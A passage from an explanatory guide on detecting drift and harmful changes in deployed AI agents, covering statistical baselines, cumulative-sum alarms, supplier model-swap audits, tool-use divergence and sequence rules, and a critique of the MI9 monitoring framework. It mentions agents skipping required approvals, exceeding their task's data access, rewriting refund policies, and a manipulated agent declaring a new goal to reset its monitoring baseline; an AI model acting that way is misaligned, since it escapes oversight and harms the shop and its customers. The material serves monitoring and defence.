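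In spring 2026, users complained about Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, although the underlying model had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. A test of the hosted model would have missed these faults because they were in the software around it. Each fault affected different users at different times, so overall quality seemed to decline inconsistently. The shop could reduce this problem by keeping separate baselines for, say, each language and product type.

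### Slow declines, improvements and old faults

A rolling baseline, such as the average of the past four weeks, adapts automatically to both harmless and harmful changes. Suppose the agent's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, and the shop raises an alert when a week's rate is at least one point above the average of the previous four. Apart from random variation, the gap stays at 0.25 points, so no alert goes off. After a year the error rate is 7.2%, or 720 wrong decisions a day. With a baseline fixed at the original 2%, the alert would have gone off in week ten.

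Improvements also cause deviations. If an engineer's repair cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, the agent has deviated from its past behavior as much as if the rate had risen to 3%. The shop should still look into any apparent improvement, in case the grader has become more lenient. So it makes sense to alert on changes in both directions and decide afterwards which are welcome.

Comparing the agent with its own past won't reveal a fault that was there from the start. If the agent has misread one clause of the policy since launch, and this causes 100 of its 200 wrong decisions a day, the first deviation will appear when somebody fixes the misreading. Checking decisions by hand against the written policy can find this fault. Comparing the agent with another one may also find it, provided the other agent doesn't misread the same clause.

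### When to reset a baseline, and who should approve it

The shop should reset a baseline when the conditions it describes have changed permanently and someone has checked that the new state is acceptable, such as after adopting a new refund policy or a new model that has passed its tests. An unexplained rise in errors is not a reason to reset the baseline, and doing so during an investigation would only silence the alert.

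Suppliers force many of these decisions. Together AI removed ten models from its shared service in August 2026 alone. It advises customers to compare a replacement with their current model on representative requests, then move traffic gradually. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts for any change to Claude Code that might make it less capable. In both cases the old and new versions run side by side for a while, so each serves as a comparable system for the other.

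A new baseline takes time to collect. A week of the shop's hand checks covers 1,400 decisions, enough to measure an error rate of 2% to within about 0.7 percentage points either way. Four weeks brings that down to about 0.4. Until then the shop should keep the old baseline running, and it should leave out any days when it knows the agent was faulty. Frequent repairs make this harder, because if engineers adjust the agent every week, four weeks of data come from four slightly different versions of it. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and interventions affects the monitoring of drift.

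Suppose the new model settles at an error rate of 3%. Resetting the baseline to 3% would mean accepting another 100 wrong decisions a day. The engineers can propose the change, but the manager responsible for refunds should approve it, because the engineers have to answer the alerts and a looser baseline would give them fewer. Whoever owns the refund policy should approve any change to the written rules. Baselines for harmless variation, such as seasonal changes in the product mix, could update automatically.

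Small changes to the baseline can add up, even when each is carefully approved. Four resets of half a percentage point each would raise the accepted error rate from 2% to 4%, and each might look reasonable compared with the one before. The manager should therefore see the launch figure next to the latest one when deciding on each reset.

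## Detecting a change in model performance

Once the shop has approved a baseline, it needs a rule for deciding when the agent's error rate has moved away from that baseline. The hand checks normally find about four wrong refunds a day, and would find about eight if the error rate doubled. Both counts vary by chance, so any rule will raise some false alarms and take some time to detect a real change. The detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the first alert.

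### Why a daily significance test raises false alarms

A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Chance produces eight or more errors on about one normal day in 20, so a count that high roughly meets the conventional standard for significance. That standard is reasonable for a single check, but the shop checks every day. If it alerts at eight or more errors, it will get about 19 false alarms a year from an agent that never changes.

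The shop can't solve this by adding each day's results to all the earlier ones and rerunning the test every morning on the growing total. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this approach with random yes-or-no results and a test that should have been wrong at most 10% of the time. The test met that limit when they ran it once at a sample size chosen beforehand. When they reran it as data arrived, the share of simulations with at least one false alarm quickly passed 10%. Each rerun can produce a false alarm, and someone who keeps rerunning the test is certain to get one eventually.

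One fix is to divide the permitted 10% among the tests, for instance giving half to the first test, a quarter to the second, and so on. The tenth test then gets less than a thousandth of the allowance, so only a very large change would count as significant. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that dividing the allowance more evenly helps but still detects less than a method designed for continuous checking.

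### The cumulative-sum method

The statistician E. S. Page published such a method in 1954, for factory inspection. A one-day test throws away what happened on the days before, according to *SPC slides 7*, a set of lecture slides from the University of the Aegean, whereas Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total. For the shop it works like this:

1. Start the total at zero.
2. Each day, add the number of errors found and subtract 5.77.
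3. If the total is below zero, set it back to zero.
4. If the total is 10 or more, send an alert.

In the following example, the error rate doubles at the start of day 4.

| Day | Errors found | Errors minus 5.77 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1.77 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | −2.77 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | +1.23 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 9 | +3.23 | 4.46 |
| 6 | 6 | +0.23 | 4.69 |
| 7 | 10 | +4.23 | 8.92 |
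| 8 | 8 | +2.23 | 11.15 (alert) |

An alert set at eight errors would have gone off on days 5, 7 and 8, but it would also go off on some normal days. Finding 40 errors in five days, when 20 are expected, is much stronger evidence of a change than the count on any one of those days.

The number 5.77 comes from comparing two explanations of the same day. If errors occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, at least approximately. A day with *x* errors is then 2^*x* · e^(−4) times as likely if the average is eight as it is if the average is four. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is

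*x* − 4 / ln 2 = *x* − 5.77,

so a day with six or more errors is evidence of a doubled rate, and a day with five or fewer is evidence against it. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios. A total of 10 therefore means that the errors since the total last left zero are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely under the doubled rate as under the normal one.

The threshold of 1,024 also limits false alarms. For a test that starts on a particular day, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1,024 while the agent is normal is at most 1 in 1,024. Resetting the total to zero in effect starts a new test every day and follows whichever has the most evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite Gary Lorden's 1971 theorem for this arrangement: if each test has a chance of at most δ of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. For the shop, that is at least 1,024 days.

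After the error rate doubles, the total grows by 8 − 5.77 = 2.23 a day on average, so to a first approximation it reaches 10 after about 4.5 days. The real average is a little over five days, because the total usually jumps past 10 instead of landing on it. The table below compares the method with alerts based on a single day's count. Its last column assumes 400 wrong refunds a day after the change.

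| Rule for an alert | Average time between false alarms | Average delay | Wrong refunds before the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more errors in a day | 20 days | 1.8 days | about 700 |
| 9 or more errors in a day | 47 days | 2.5 days | about 1,000 |
| 12 or more errors in a day | about 1,100 days | 9 days | about 3,600 |
| Running total of 10 or more | at least 1,024 days | 4.5 days | about 1,800 |

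The one-day rule with a similar false alarm rate takes twice as long as the cumulative sum to detect the change. The rules that alert at eight or nine errors are faster only because they allow far more false alarms. Which is better depends on how much a false alarm burdens the people who investigate it. But George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no rule with equally rare false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than the cumulative sum, provided that the user knows the error rates before and after the change.

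### What the cumulative sum assumes

The shop can't know the second rate in advance because it depends on how bad the fault is. Subtracting 5.77 each day works best for detecting a doubling of the error rate. If the rate rises only to 3%, the daily count averages six, the total grows by an average of just 0.23 a day, and the alert takes about three weeks. If the rate triples, the alert takes about two days. A shop that cares about smaller changes can subtract a smaller number and raise the threshold, but it will then detect a doubling more slowly.

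Estimating the normal rate accurately matters even more. If the agent's true error rate has always been 2.5% and the shop has underestimated it, the total falls by only 0.77 on an average day, and false alarms become far more frequent. This is a real risk because the estimate still has a margin of error after four weeks of hand checks.

The calculation also assumes that staff check 200 random cases every day and judge them by the same standard, and that errors are independent. One wrong product listing could cause ten wrong refunds in an afternoon. If errors cluster like this, the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, and the total reaches 10 more often by chance.

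A second running total can detect improvements, though more slowly. To detect a fall from four errors a day to two, the shop would add 2.89 to the total each day and subtract that day's errors. Even a day with no errors adds only 2.89, and the alert takes about 11 days.

The shop could get a faster alert by applying the method to the grader model's flags. With the grader from the earlier example, a doubled error rate raises the flags from about 28 an hour to 35. A cumulative sum updated every hour would detect that increase in about 12 hours, with false alarms still at least 1,024 days apart on average. This holds only if the grader has not changed.

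### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

Newer methods need fewer assumptions about what the change will look like. Many of them are based on betting. A bettor starts with $1 and repeatedly bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If it is true, the bettor can't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%. Reaching $100 is therefore strong evidence of a change. The bettor's wealth over time is an example of an e-process, a measure of evidence that remains valid no matter how often people check it.

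The ratio behind the cumulative sum is a bet of this kind. A day with eight errors multiplies the bettor's money by 2⁸ · e^(−4), or about 4.7, and a day with four multiplies it by about 0.3. A bettor who bets everything from the first day therefore has almost nothing left after 30 normal days, and would need about 24 days of doubled errors to get back to $1. The cumulative sum avoids this by topping the bettor back up to $1 whenever the money falls below that. As a result, it can limit how often false alarms occur, but not the chance of ever raising one. For an agent that runs for years, a limit on how often they occur is probably more useful.

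Podkopaev and Ramdas built a test that assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed, except that the loss from a single error has a maximum. Before deployment, the test calculates an upper limit for the model's true error rate. After deployment, it repeatedly updates a lower limit for the error rate since deployment, which stays valid however often someone checks it. The test sends an alert when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a user-chosen tolerance, so changes that do little harm don't trigger an alert.

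One experiment used images of handwritten digits distorted in several ways. Only moving the digit within the frame consistently harmed the network's performance, although to a person this is arguably the mildest of the distortions. Another experiment used photographs with three levels of added fog, and only the thickest consistently harmed performance. The test needs the correct answers, though they may arrive late.

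Its error rate is an average since deployment, so a long good record can hide a new fault. If the refund agent had an error rate of 2% for 100 days and then 4%, its average would take another 100 days to reach 3%. Starting a new test every day, as in Lorden's theorem, removes this problem. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes one way to do this for harmful changes, and the expected detection delay shrinks as the harm grows.

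### Conformal martingales and WATCH

Another family of tests uses ranks. For each new case whose outcome is known, the program measures the error in the model's prediction and ranks it among the earlier errors. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so no one can expect to profit by betting on them. If a bettor does make money, for example by betting that large errors will become more common, that is evidence that something has changed. Statisticians call the bettor's wealth a conformal test martingale. A martingale is a quantity that neither rises nor falls on average, as is true of the bettor's wealth when nothing has changed.

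These tests detect any change, including harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is meant to correct this by adapting to mild changes in the inputs. When a separate test finds that the inputs have changed, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, and it sends an alert only if the results still look unusual.

One test of WATCH used a survey of medical spending, where the model gave a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. After the 500th of 3,000 cases, the mix of people was changed in a way that still left the ranges correct at least 90% of the time. The standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not.

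In three datasets where researchers changed the relationship between inputs and correct answers, WATCH took 116, 190 and 173 cases on average to detect the change, while the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537, 603 and 803. Both tests limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

Much of WATCH's apparent three- to fivefold speed advantage here comes from the choice of method it was compared with. Podkopaev and Ramdas also have a restarting version of their method, designed for detecting changes. Prinster and colleagues compared it with a restarting version of WATCH at the same average time between false alarms. The delays were nearly equal on two of the datasets (102 cases against 111, and 156 against 154), and WATCH was clearly faster on the third (143 against 193). WATCH also scales better, because its computing time grows in proportion to the number of cases, while the other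 method's grows with the square of that number.

The main theorem in the first four versions of the paper was also incorrect because it lacked an assumption about how past cases may influence new ones. The fifth version adds it, and Prinster and colleagues state that the assumption holds in the setting they tested, so the experimental results remain valid. WATCH detected the harmful changes about as fast as the plain martingale did, but its weighting led to fewer alerts about harmless changes.

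### Comparing inputs, and why most alerts are harmless

All these tests need correct answers, which often arrive late. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) gives this as the reason many detectors use only inputs. These detectors compute a single number, such as a distance between distributions, to measure how much recent inputs differ from a reference set, and alert when that number exceeds a threshold.

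With 10,000 requests a day, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant for the shop. Suppose coats rise from 10% of requests to 11.5%. The daily share would seldom move by more than 0.6 percentage points by chance, so the change is almost certainly real. But even if the agent gets coats wrong twice as often as everything else, its overall error rate rises only from 2% to about 2.03%, or about three more wrong refunds a day. The detector would correctly flag a change in the inputs, but the shop would have almost nothing to fix.

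In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) give some idea of how common this is. They removed part of the training data so that a model would be weak on certain groups, then gradually brought those groups back, creating 7,273 artificial changes across four datasets. They designed the changes to expose a weakness, but a test with access to the correct answers detected a rise in average error in only 1,218 of them, or 17%. Some of the others may have caused rises too small for the test to detect.

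### Detecting harm without labels

Amoukou and colleagues designed a test to detect only harmful changes, without needing correct answers after deployment. They first train a second model to predict, from the input alone, how large the first model's error will be. Then they use labelled cases to choose a cut-off for the predicted error, so that at most about 20% of the cases above it have small errors. After deployment, the test tracks the share of new cases above the cut-off and raises an alert when that share has risen by more than chance would explain.

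The second model only has to rank most of the bad cases above most of the good ones, which is easier than predicting each error accurately. In the main experiments, it explained just 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors, yet the test detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alerts were false. A simpler method that averaged the predicted errors detected 67% of the harmful changes, and 41% of its alerts were false.

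Natural changes were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict income from US census data in one state in 2014, then applied them to other states and to years up to 2018. The test detected 48% of the harmful changes, compared with 1% for the simpler method, and only 2% of its alerts were false. Its alerts came after about 430 cases on average.

The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that the share of cases wrongly placed above the cut-off doesn't grow after deployment. Nobody can check this assumption without labels. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of it in their data. Like any signal computed from inputs alone, the test also can't detect concept drift, such as when the shop stops accepting worn shoes.

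Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object to assumptions of this sort and use a few true labels instead. Their estimate of the error rate has two parts:

estimated error rate = *w* · (error rate that a labelling model reports on the unlabelled cases) + (true error rate on the hand-labelled cases − *w* · error rate that the labelling model reports on those same cases).

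The second part cancels the labelling model's bias, so the estimate is right on average even if that model is poor. The weight *w* determines how much the estimate relies on the labelling model, and the program keeps adjusting this weight based on earlier results.

One experiment used a small language model answering exam-style questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The method sent an alert at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a test that used only the true labels. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the alert came at about step 450. On images, the delay was about 160 steps instead of 200, while a method without any true labels sent no alert in the period tested. These gains are modest. The standard setting also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising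 a false alarm, which is much higher than most organisations would want.

The shop already has what the method needs, 200 hand checks a day and a grader that reads everything. But errors are rare and most of the grader's flags are false, so the grader adds little. At the best weight, the combined estimate is about as precise as 257 hand checks would be. At a weight of 1, it would be less precise than the 200 hand checks alone. The main benefit for the shop is that new hand checks correct for the grader's errors every day, so an unannounced change in the grader would not bias this estimate, although it would bias the fixed correction described earlier.

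### Has the supplier changed the model?

The shop can also test the model inside its agent directly. It doesn't need to know the correct answers, because it only compares the model's replies with its earlier replies or with those of a reference copy.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that sends the same prompts to two sources and compares their replies position by position. The test concludes that the models differ if replies from the same source match each other more often than replies from different sources do, and the gap is larger than randomly shuffling the two sets would produce. With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, it detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77.4% of the time (the median across versions), at a false alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at detecting a model run with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. It nearly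 always detected a swap for a completely different model, but detected swaps between close relatives in Meta's Llama family only about 75% of the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints gave replies that differed from those of the model Meta had published. Together AI's endpoints all passed; Liang co-founded the company, which the paper discloses. One company's version of Llama 3 was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Different answers are not necessarily worse. On a programming test, the measured distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

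Cost matters when a test runs every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues send only the letter "x" and record the probabilities that the model assigns to the first piece of its reply. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so their test compares averages. They made 290 altered versions of five small models, some with only one extra training step, and measured how well each test separated altered from unaltered models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with their method and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

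The cheap test works only if the supplier reveals these probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many suppliers, revealed them. A supplier could also recognise the test. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 pieces of output from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own service.

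Hourly testing also brings back the problem of repeated significance tests. At a 5% false alarm rate, testing every hour for a year (8,760 tests) would raise about 440 false alarms per endpoint. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored real suppliers, they counted a change only if the reading was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. This rule surely removed most false alarms, but it means the 0.915 from the laboratory does not measure how many real changes they detected.

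### Partial substitution and honest variation

A dishonest supplier could send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test meant to detect this, using prompts that look like ordinary traffic so that the supplier can't treat the auditor's requests differently. A very sensitive test may also flag every honest supplier, because they run the same model on different hardware and software, which changes its replies slightly.

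*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its test, run on real suppliers of two model families, stayed within its false alarm limit on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. It needed a few hundred requests, costing a few cents, to detect a supplier that replaced the model on 10% of requests. Twenty-six endpoints are too few to establish a very low false alarm rate, because even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

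Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing on three unofficial resellers and found, for instance, that one reseller's GPT-5 gave different answers from the official one on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns against treating a pass as a guarantee, because the test covers only the replies it sampled. A model could pass on encyclopaedia text and still handle refunds differently, so the shop should use some real refund requests as prompts.

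An alert from one of these tests means the model has probably changed, but it doesn't show whether refunds have got worse. To find out, the shop's staff could check 800 random refunds the next day instead of 200. They would expect about 16 errors at the old rate and 32 at double that rate. That difference is large enough to distinguish the two rates in one day, while the running total would take most of a week.

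## Detecting deviations in what an agent does

Counting wrong decisions and testing the model both treat each answer separately. But an agent may take several steps to settle one refund, and steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. An agent's trajectory is the sequence of steps it takes on one task.

### How harmless steps add up

Suppose a customer asks the refund agent for $40 back on a scratched $60 lamp, and the agent pays. Ten minutes later, in the same conversation, the customer asks for another $40 because the bulb was missing, and the agent pays again. Either payment might be reasonable, but the customer has now received $80 for a $60 lamp.

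Banks have the same problem with structuring, where someone splits a large sum into transfers small enough to stay below a regulator's threshold. Marín and Chaudhary (2026) point out in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* that a single transfer of $4,800 is normal, while five in a row to the same destination suggest fraud.

An agent can deviate by skipping a required step. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a trading agent that researches a market, consults a client, assesses the risk and places a trade. The bank allows each of these steps but also requires someone independent to approve the trade after the analysis, and a missing approval can't be detected from any single event in the log. An agent can also take steps that no longer fit its task. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) gives the example of a hospital agent that is supposed to summarise one patient's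 record but starts sending queries across the whole database, each of which looks much like the permitted one.

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Component Testing* that people should validate whole trajectories in context, because many failures come from how an agent's parts work together. They sorted 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems by main concern, and found that 105 dealt mainly with behaviour and only 14 with whether a system stays acceptable over time. These counts don't measure the papers' quality, but they suggest that there is little research on drift in agents.

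### Comparing how often the agent uses each tool

The cheapest way to look for a change in behaviour is to count tool calls and ignore their order. Suppose the refund agent's calls shift like this from one week to the next:

| Tool | Old share (*p*) | New share (*q*) | Average (*m*) | Contribution, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 40% | 45% | 42.5% | 0.0011 |
| Check the policy | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0.0377 |
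| Issue a refund | 25% | 40% | 32.5% | 0.0126 |
| Escalate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0514 |

The last column breaks down the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which condenses all these differences into one number:

divergence = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*),

where the sums run over the tools. It is 0 bits if the shares stay the same and 1 bit if the agent stops using all its old tools and uses only new ones. For the policy check, the calculation is

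½ × [0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.20) + 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.20)] = ½ × (0.1755 − 0.1) = 0.0377.

The policy check accounts for almost three quarters of the total, so the breakdown at least tells an engineer where to look first.

A divergence of 0.05 bits is far more than chance would produce, so the agent's behaviour has almost certainly changed. If calls were independent, a sample of 1,000 calls from an unchanged agent would differ from a well-measured baseline by about 0.0005 bits on average.

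The divergence doesn't show whether the change is bad. A score of 0.05 bits could mean that the policy tool has broken and the agent is paying refunds without checking the policy, or that an engineer has built the policy check into the refund tool, so the agent no longer needs a separate call. The divergence is also symmetric, so a repair that restored the old shares would score exactly as high as the fault did.

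A low divergence doesn't mean the agent is following the rules either. If the agent began paying refunds before checking the policy, every refund would break the shop's rule, but the divergence would be zero because the agent would still use each tool as often as before.

How large a divergence should raise an alert depends on the number of calls, because small samples vary more. RiskGate, the monitoring system that Marín and Chaudhary propose, sets its threshold by simulation. It draws 5,000 samples of 200 calls from the baseline and picks a threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed. It uses a related measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the new shares directly with the old ones:

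Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) = 0.19 bits for the refund agent.

With these four tools, the simulated threshold would be about 0.046 bits, so 200 calls would almost always be enough to reveal the change.

RiskGate makes a second comparison on the outcomes of the last 300 transactions. Each comparison has a false alarm rate of 0.5%, so the chance that a single check using both raises a false alarm is at most 1%. But an agent that makes 20,000 calls a day produces 100 separate samples of 200 calls, so the tool comparison alone would raise a false alarm about every two days. The simulation also treats calls as independent, whereas a real agent's calls depend on earlier ones, which could make the true rate higher or lower.

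### Rules about the order of events

A rule such as "check the policy before each refund" does depend on order. A program can enforce it with a state machine, which is always in one of a few states and moves between them when particular events occur. The shop would run one for each order:

1. Start in the state "unchecked".
2. If the agent checks the policy for this order, move to "checked".
3. If the agent issues a refund from "checked", allow it and go back to "unchecked".
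4. If the agent issues a refund from "unchecked", report a violation.

The machine returns to "unchecked" after each payment, so each refund needs its own check. If the agent made the second lamp payment without a new check, the machine would detect it.

In the new week, the agent makes ten policy checks for every 40 refunds. At most ten of those refunds can have their own check, so at least 30 of the 40 break the rule. In the old week, it made 30 checks for every 25 refunds, so every refund could have had one. The shares give only the minimum number of violations, and the actual number could be higher if the agent made some checks after paying or before refusing a request. The state machine would find the actual violations and identify which customers to look at.

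The shoe promotion could account for only about 30 of the 75 unchecked refunds in every 100, because shoes made up 30% of refunds on its first day. The rule still shows only that the agent's actions no longer match what somebody wrote down, so it doesn't distinguish a broken policy tool from a check that engineers have moved inside the refund tool.

State machines take little compute to run. In MI9, the framework that Wang and colleagues developed at Barclays for controlling agents while they work, the time needed to process an event grows only with the number of active rules. Most rules cover fewer than ten events, which also lets people audit them. As described, however, MI9 keeps a separate set of machines for each agent. That would be too coarse for the refund agent, which handles thousands of orders, because a policy check on one customer's order would permit a refund on another's. A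 rule needs a separate machine for each thing it applies to, which here means each order.

Comparing frequencies and checking sequences catch different deviations. In one of Marín and Chaudhary's worked examples, their overall index of the agent's health stays in its safe range during a structuring attack, while a separate sequence check blocks the final transfer. The sequence check works only because someone had already included a description of structuring in it.

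### When a required event arrives late

Sequence rules depend on events reaching the monitor in time. One of MI9's rules requires a manager to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds after an agent starts it. Otherwise, the monitor may report a violation. The monitor can reorder events that arrive only slightly late. Wang and colleagues say that if events arrive later than that, the monitor may miss a violation but can never raise a false alarm, so it "will never halt a legitimate workflow by mistake."

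A late approval shows that this can't be right:

| Time | What happens | What the monitor knows |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The agent starts a transfer | A transfer is waiting for approval |
| 12:00:40 | A manager approves it | Nothing new, because the message is stuck in a queue |
| 12:01:00 | The 60 seconds run out | No approval has arrived, so it reports a violation |
| 12:01:10 | The approval message arrives | The approval was on time |

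The manager followed the rule, so the monitor's alarm was false. If the alarm also stopped the transfer, it halted legitimate work.

The claim holds for simple prohibitions. If a rule forbids the agent to export customer data and the export event gets lost, the monitor misses a violation. But if a rule requires an event and that event gets lost, the monitor reports a violation that didn't happen. Under the refund rule, a proper payment also looks like a violation if the policy check reaches the monitor after the refund.

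The monitor could wait another two minutes before it reports anything, and then judge the approval by the time the manager gave it. That would prevent this false alarm but delay every real alarm by two minutes. For transfers, the bank could instead hold the money until the approval arrives, so a slow message would delay the payment but not raise a false alarm.

### MI9's events and baselines

MI9 tries to combine these methods, and it starts by recording more than tool calls. It sorts events into three kinds.

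| Kind of event | Examples in MI9 | What it might be for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Starting a plan, setting a goal, reading from memory | Deciding to treat a request as a claim for damaged goods |
| Action | Calling a tool, requesting authorisation | Issuing the refund |
| Coordination | Messaging another agent, starting a subagent, escalating to a person | Passing the case to staff |

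Each event also records which agent it came from, how risky that agent is and which policies apply. The format extends OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does.

Wang and colleagues think most violations begin with cognitive events, such as an agent revising its goal, which ordinary monitoring doesn't record. Whether MI9 can record them depends on the framework that runs the agent, since some frameworks expose plans and memory while others mainly expose actions. Even a recorded plan is only text the model produced, and it may not be the real reason for what the agent did next.

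To decide how closely to monitor an agent, MI9 scores it from 0 to 3 on each of 12 capabilities, including planning, learning from results and keeping memories between sessions, and divides the total by 36. An agent that scores above 0.75 is in the highest of four risk tiers. In one illustration, a customer support agent starts rewriting the company's refund policies during live chats, and its score becomes 0.71. The formula can't produce that number, since 25/36 is 0.69 and 26/36 is 0.72, so the illustration was presumably made up by hand.

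MI9's most useful idea for telling good changes from bad ones is the goal-conditioned baseline, a separate record of normal behaviour for each goal an agent may have. During the shoe promotion, for example, MI9 would compare the refund agent only with its earlier behaviour under the promotion goal, so a drop in policy checks under that same goal would stand out.

MI9 uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence for tool use and the order of events, and the Mann-Whitney test for quantities such as response times. The Mann-Whitney test ranks the old and new values together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. MI9 treats a deviation as a reason for closer monitoring or review, but counts a broken sequence rule as a violation.

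All this requires MI9 to identify the agent's goal. If it accepted whatever goal the agent declared, a manipulated agent could declare a new goal and get a new baseline to match. Wang and colleagues propose accepting a new goal only when the agent's behaviour and outside information support it. For the refund agent, the safest source of outside information is probably the shop's record of promotions, which the agent can't edit.

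A new goal also has no history, so on the first day of the promotion MI9 would have to use a baseline from a similar goal or start with cautious thresholds. It later adjusts those thresholds to the variation it has recorded, so they can adapt to a slow decline, as any rolling baseline can.

### How well MI9 was tested

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios and report that it detected 99.81% of violations. They compared it with two existing tools, OpenTelemetry and LangSmith, each paired with a program that enforces written policies.

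| | MI9 | OpenTelemetry | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| Violations with an earlier warning sign | 67% | 34% | 11% |
| Attempted violations blocked | 58% | 12% | 2% |

The last row matters most for irreversible actions. Even in its own test, MI9 failed to block about 42% of attempted violations, though it detected nearly all of them.

The 99.81% result is weak evidence of how MI9 would perform on a real agent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the governance logs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated the scores from those logs. The judging model didn't see the correct answers and had different instructions from the model that wrote the scenarios. But models from one family may well treat similar behavior as violations, and invented violations tend to be clearer than real ones. If a model also generated the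 record of what each monitoring system would have detected, the scores partly reflect that model's predictions of how the systems would perform.

The comparison also favours MI9 because the simulated events follow MI9's format, and the two rival systems couldn't use its cognitive events. Those systems ran on default settings, while MI9's settings were tuned to limit the cost of its interventions.

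The test scenarios also don't match what MI9 is for. Wang and colleagues say it covers drifting goals, skipped policy steps, agents gaining permissions they shouldn't have, and failures between agents. They exclude harms from training data. Yet 111 scenarios are about data poisoning and only nine are about gaining extra permissions. The list of attack types has no category for drifting goals or skipped steps, though some scenarios may include them under other headings.

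MI9's table also lists a "false positive rate" of 0.0121%, but this differs from the usual false alarm rate. Wang and colleagues divide false alarms by all detections, while the usual rate divides them by all normal cases. The difference can be large. The grader model from earlier flagged 670 of 10,000 refunds, and 490 of those flagged were correct refunds. Its usual false alarm rate is 5% (490 of 9,800 correct refunds), but under MI9's definition it would be 73% (490 of 670).

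MI9's version, the share of detections that are false, also depends on how common violations are, so it can make a monitor look better in a test than it would be in practice. MI9's test had 671 scenarios with an attack and 362 benign ones. Suppose a monitor caught every attack and 1% of its detections were false. It would raise about seven false alarms, which is 1.9% of the benign scenarios. The shop has 9,800 correct refunds a day and only 200 wrong ones. At the same 1.9% rate, the monitor would raise about 180 false alarms alongside 200 true ones, so nearly half of its detections would be false.

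Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs testing in live systems and against people who attack the monitor. We can't tell from this experiment whether their sequence rules and goal-conditioned baselines work well.

### Simulated drift

How often an agent needs checking depends partly on how quickly its behaviour drifts. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) examined 847 workflows in which several agents cooperate and found that detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions. Systems that had drifted succeeded at 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

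Rath simulated all 847 workflows, modelling how agents based on GPT-4 and two older Claude models might behave. The simulation's settings determined which answers counted as correct. The figure of 73 therefore follows from assumptions about how agents drift. It is a hypothesis that someone could test by running real agents for a few hundred interactions. The paper's very low *p*-values show only that the simulated groups differ.

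Rath measures drift with an Agent Stability Index, a weighted average of 12 measures that each run from 0 to 1. They cover answer consistency (30% of the weight), tool use (25%), coordination between agents (25%), and boundaries such as answer length and how often people have to step in (20%). The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Rath flags drift if the index falls below 0.75 in three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

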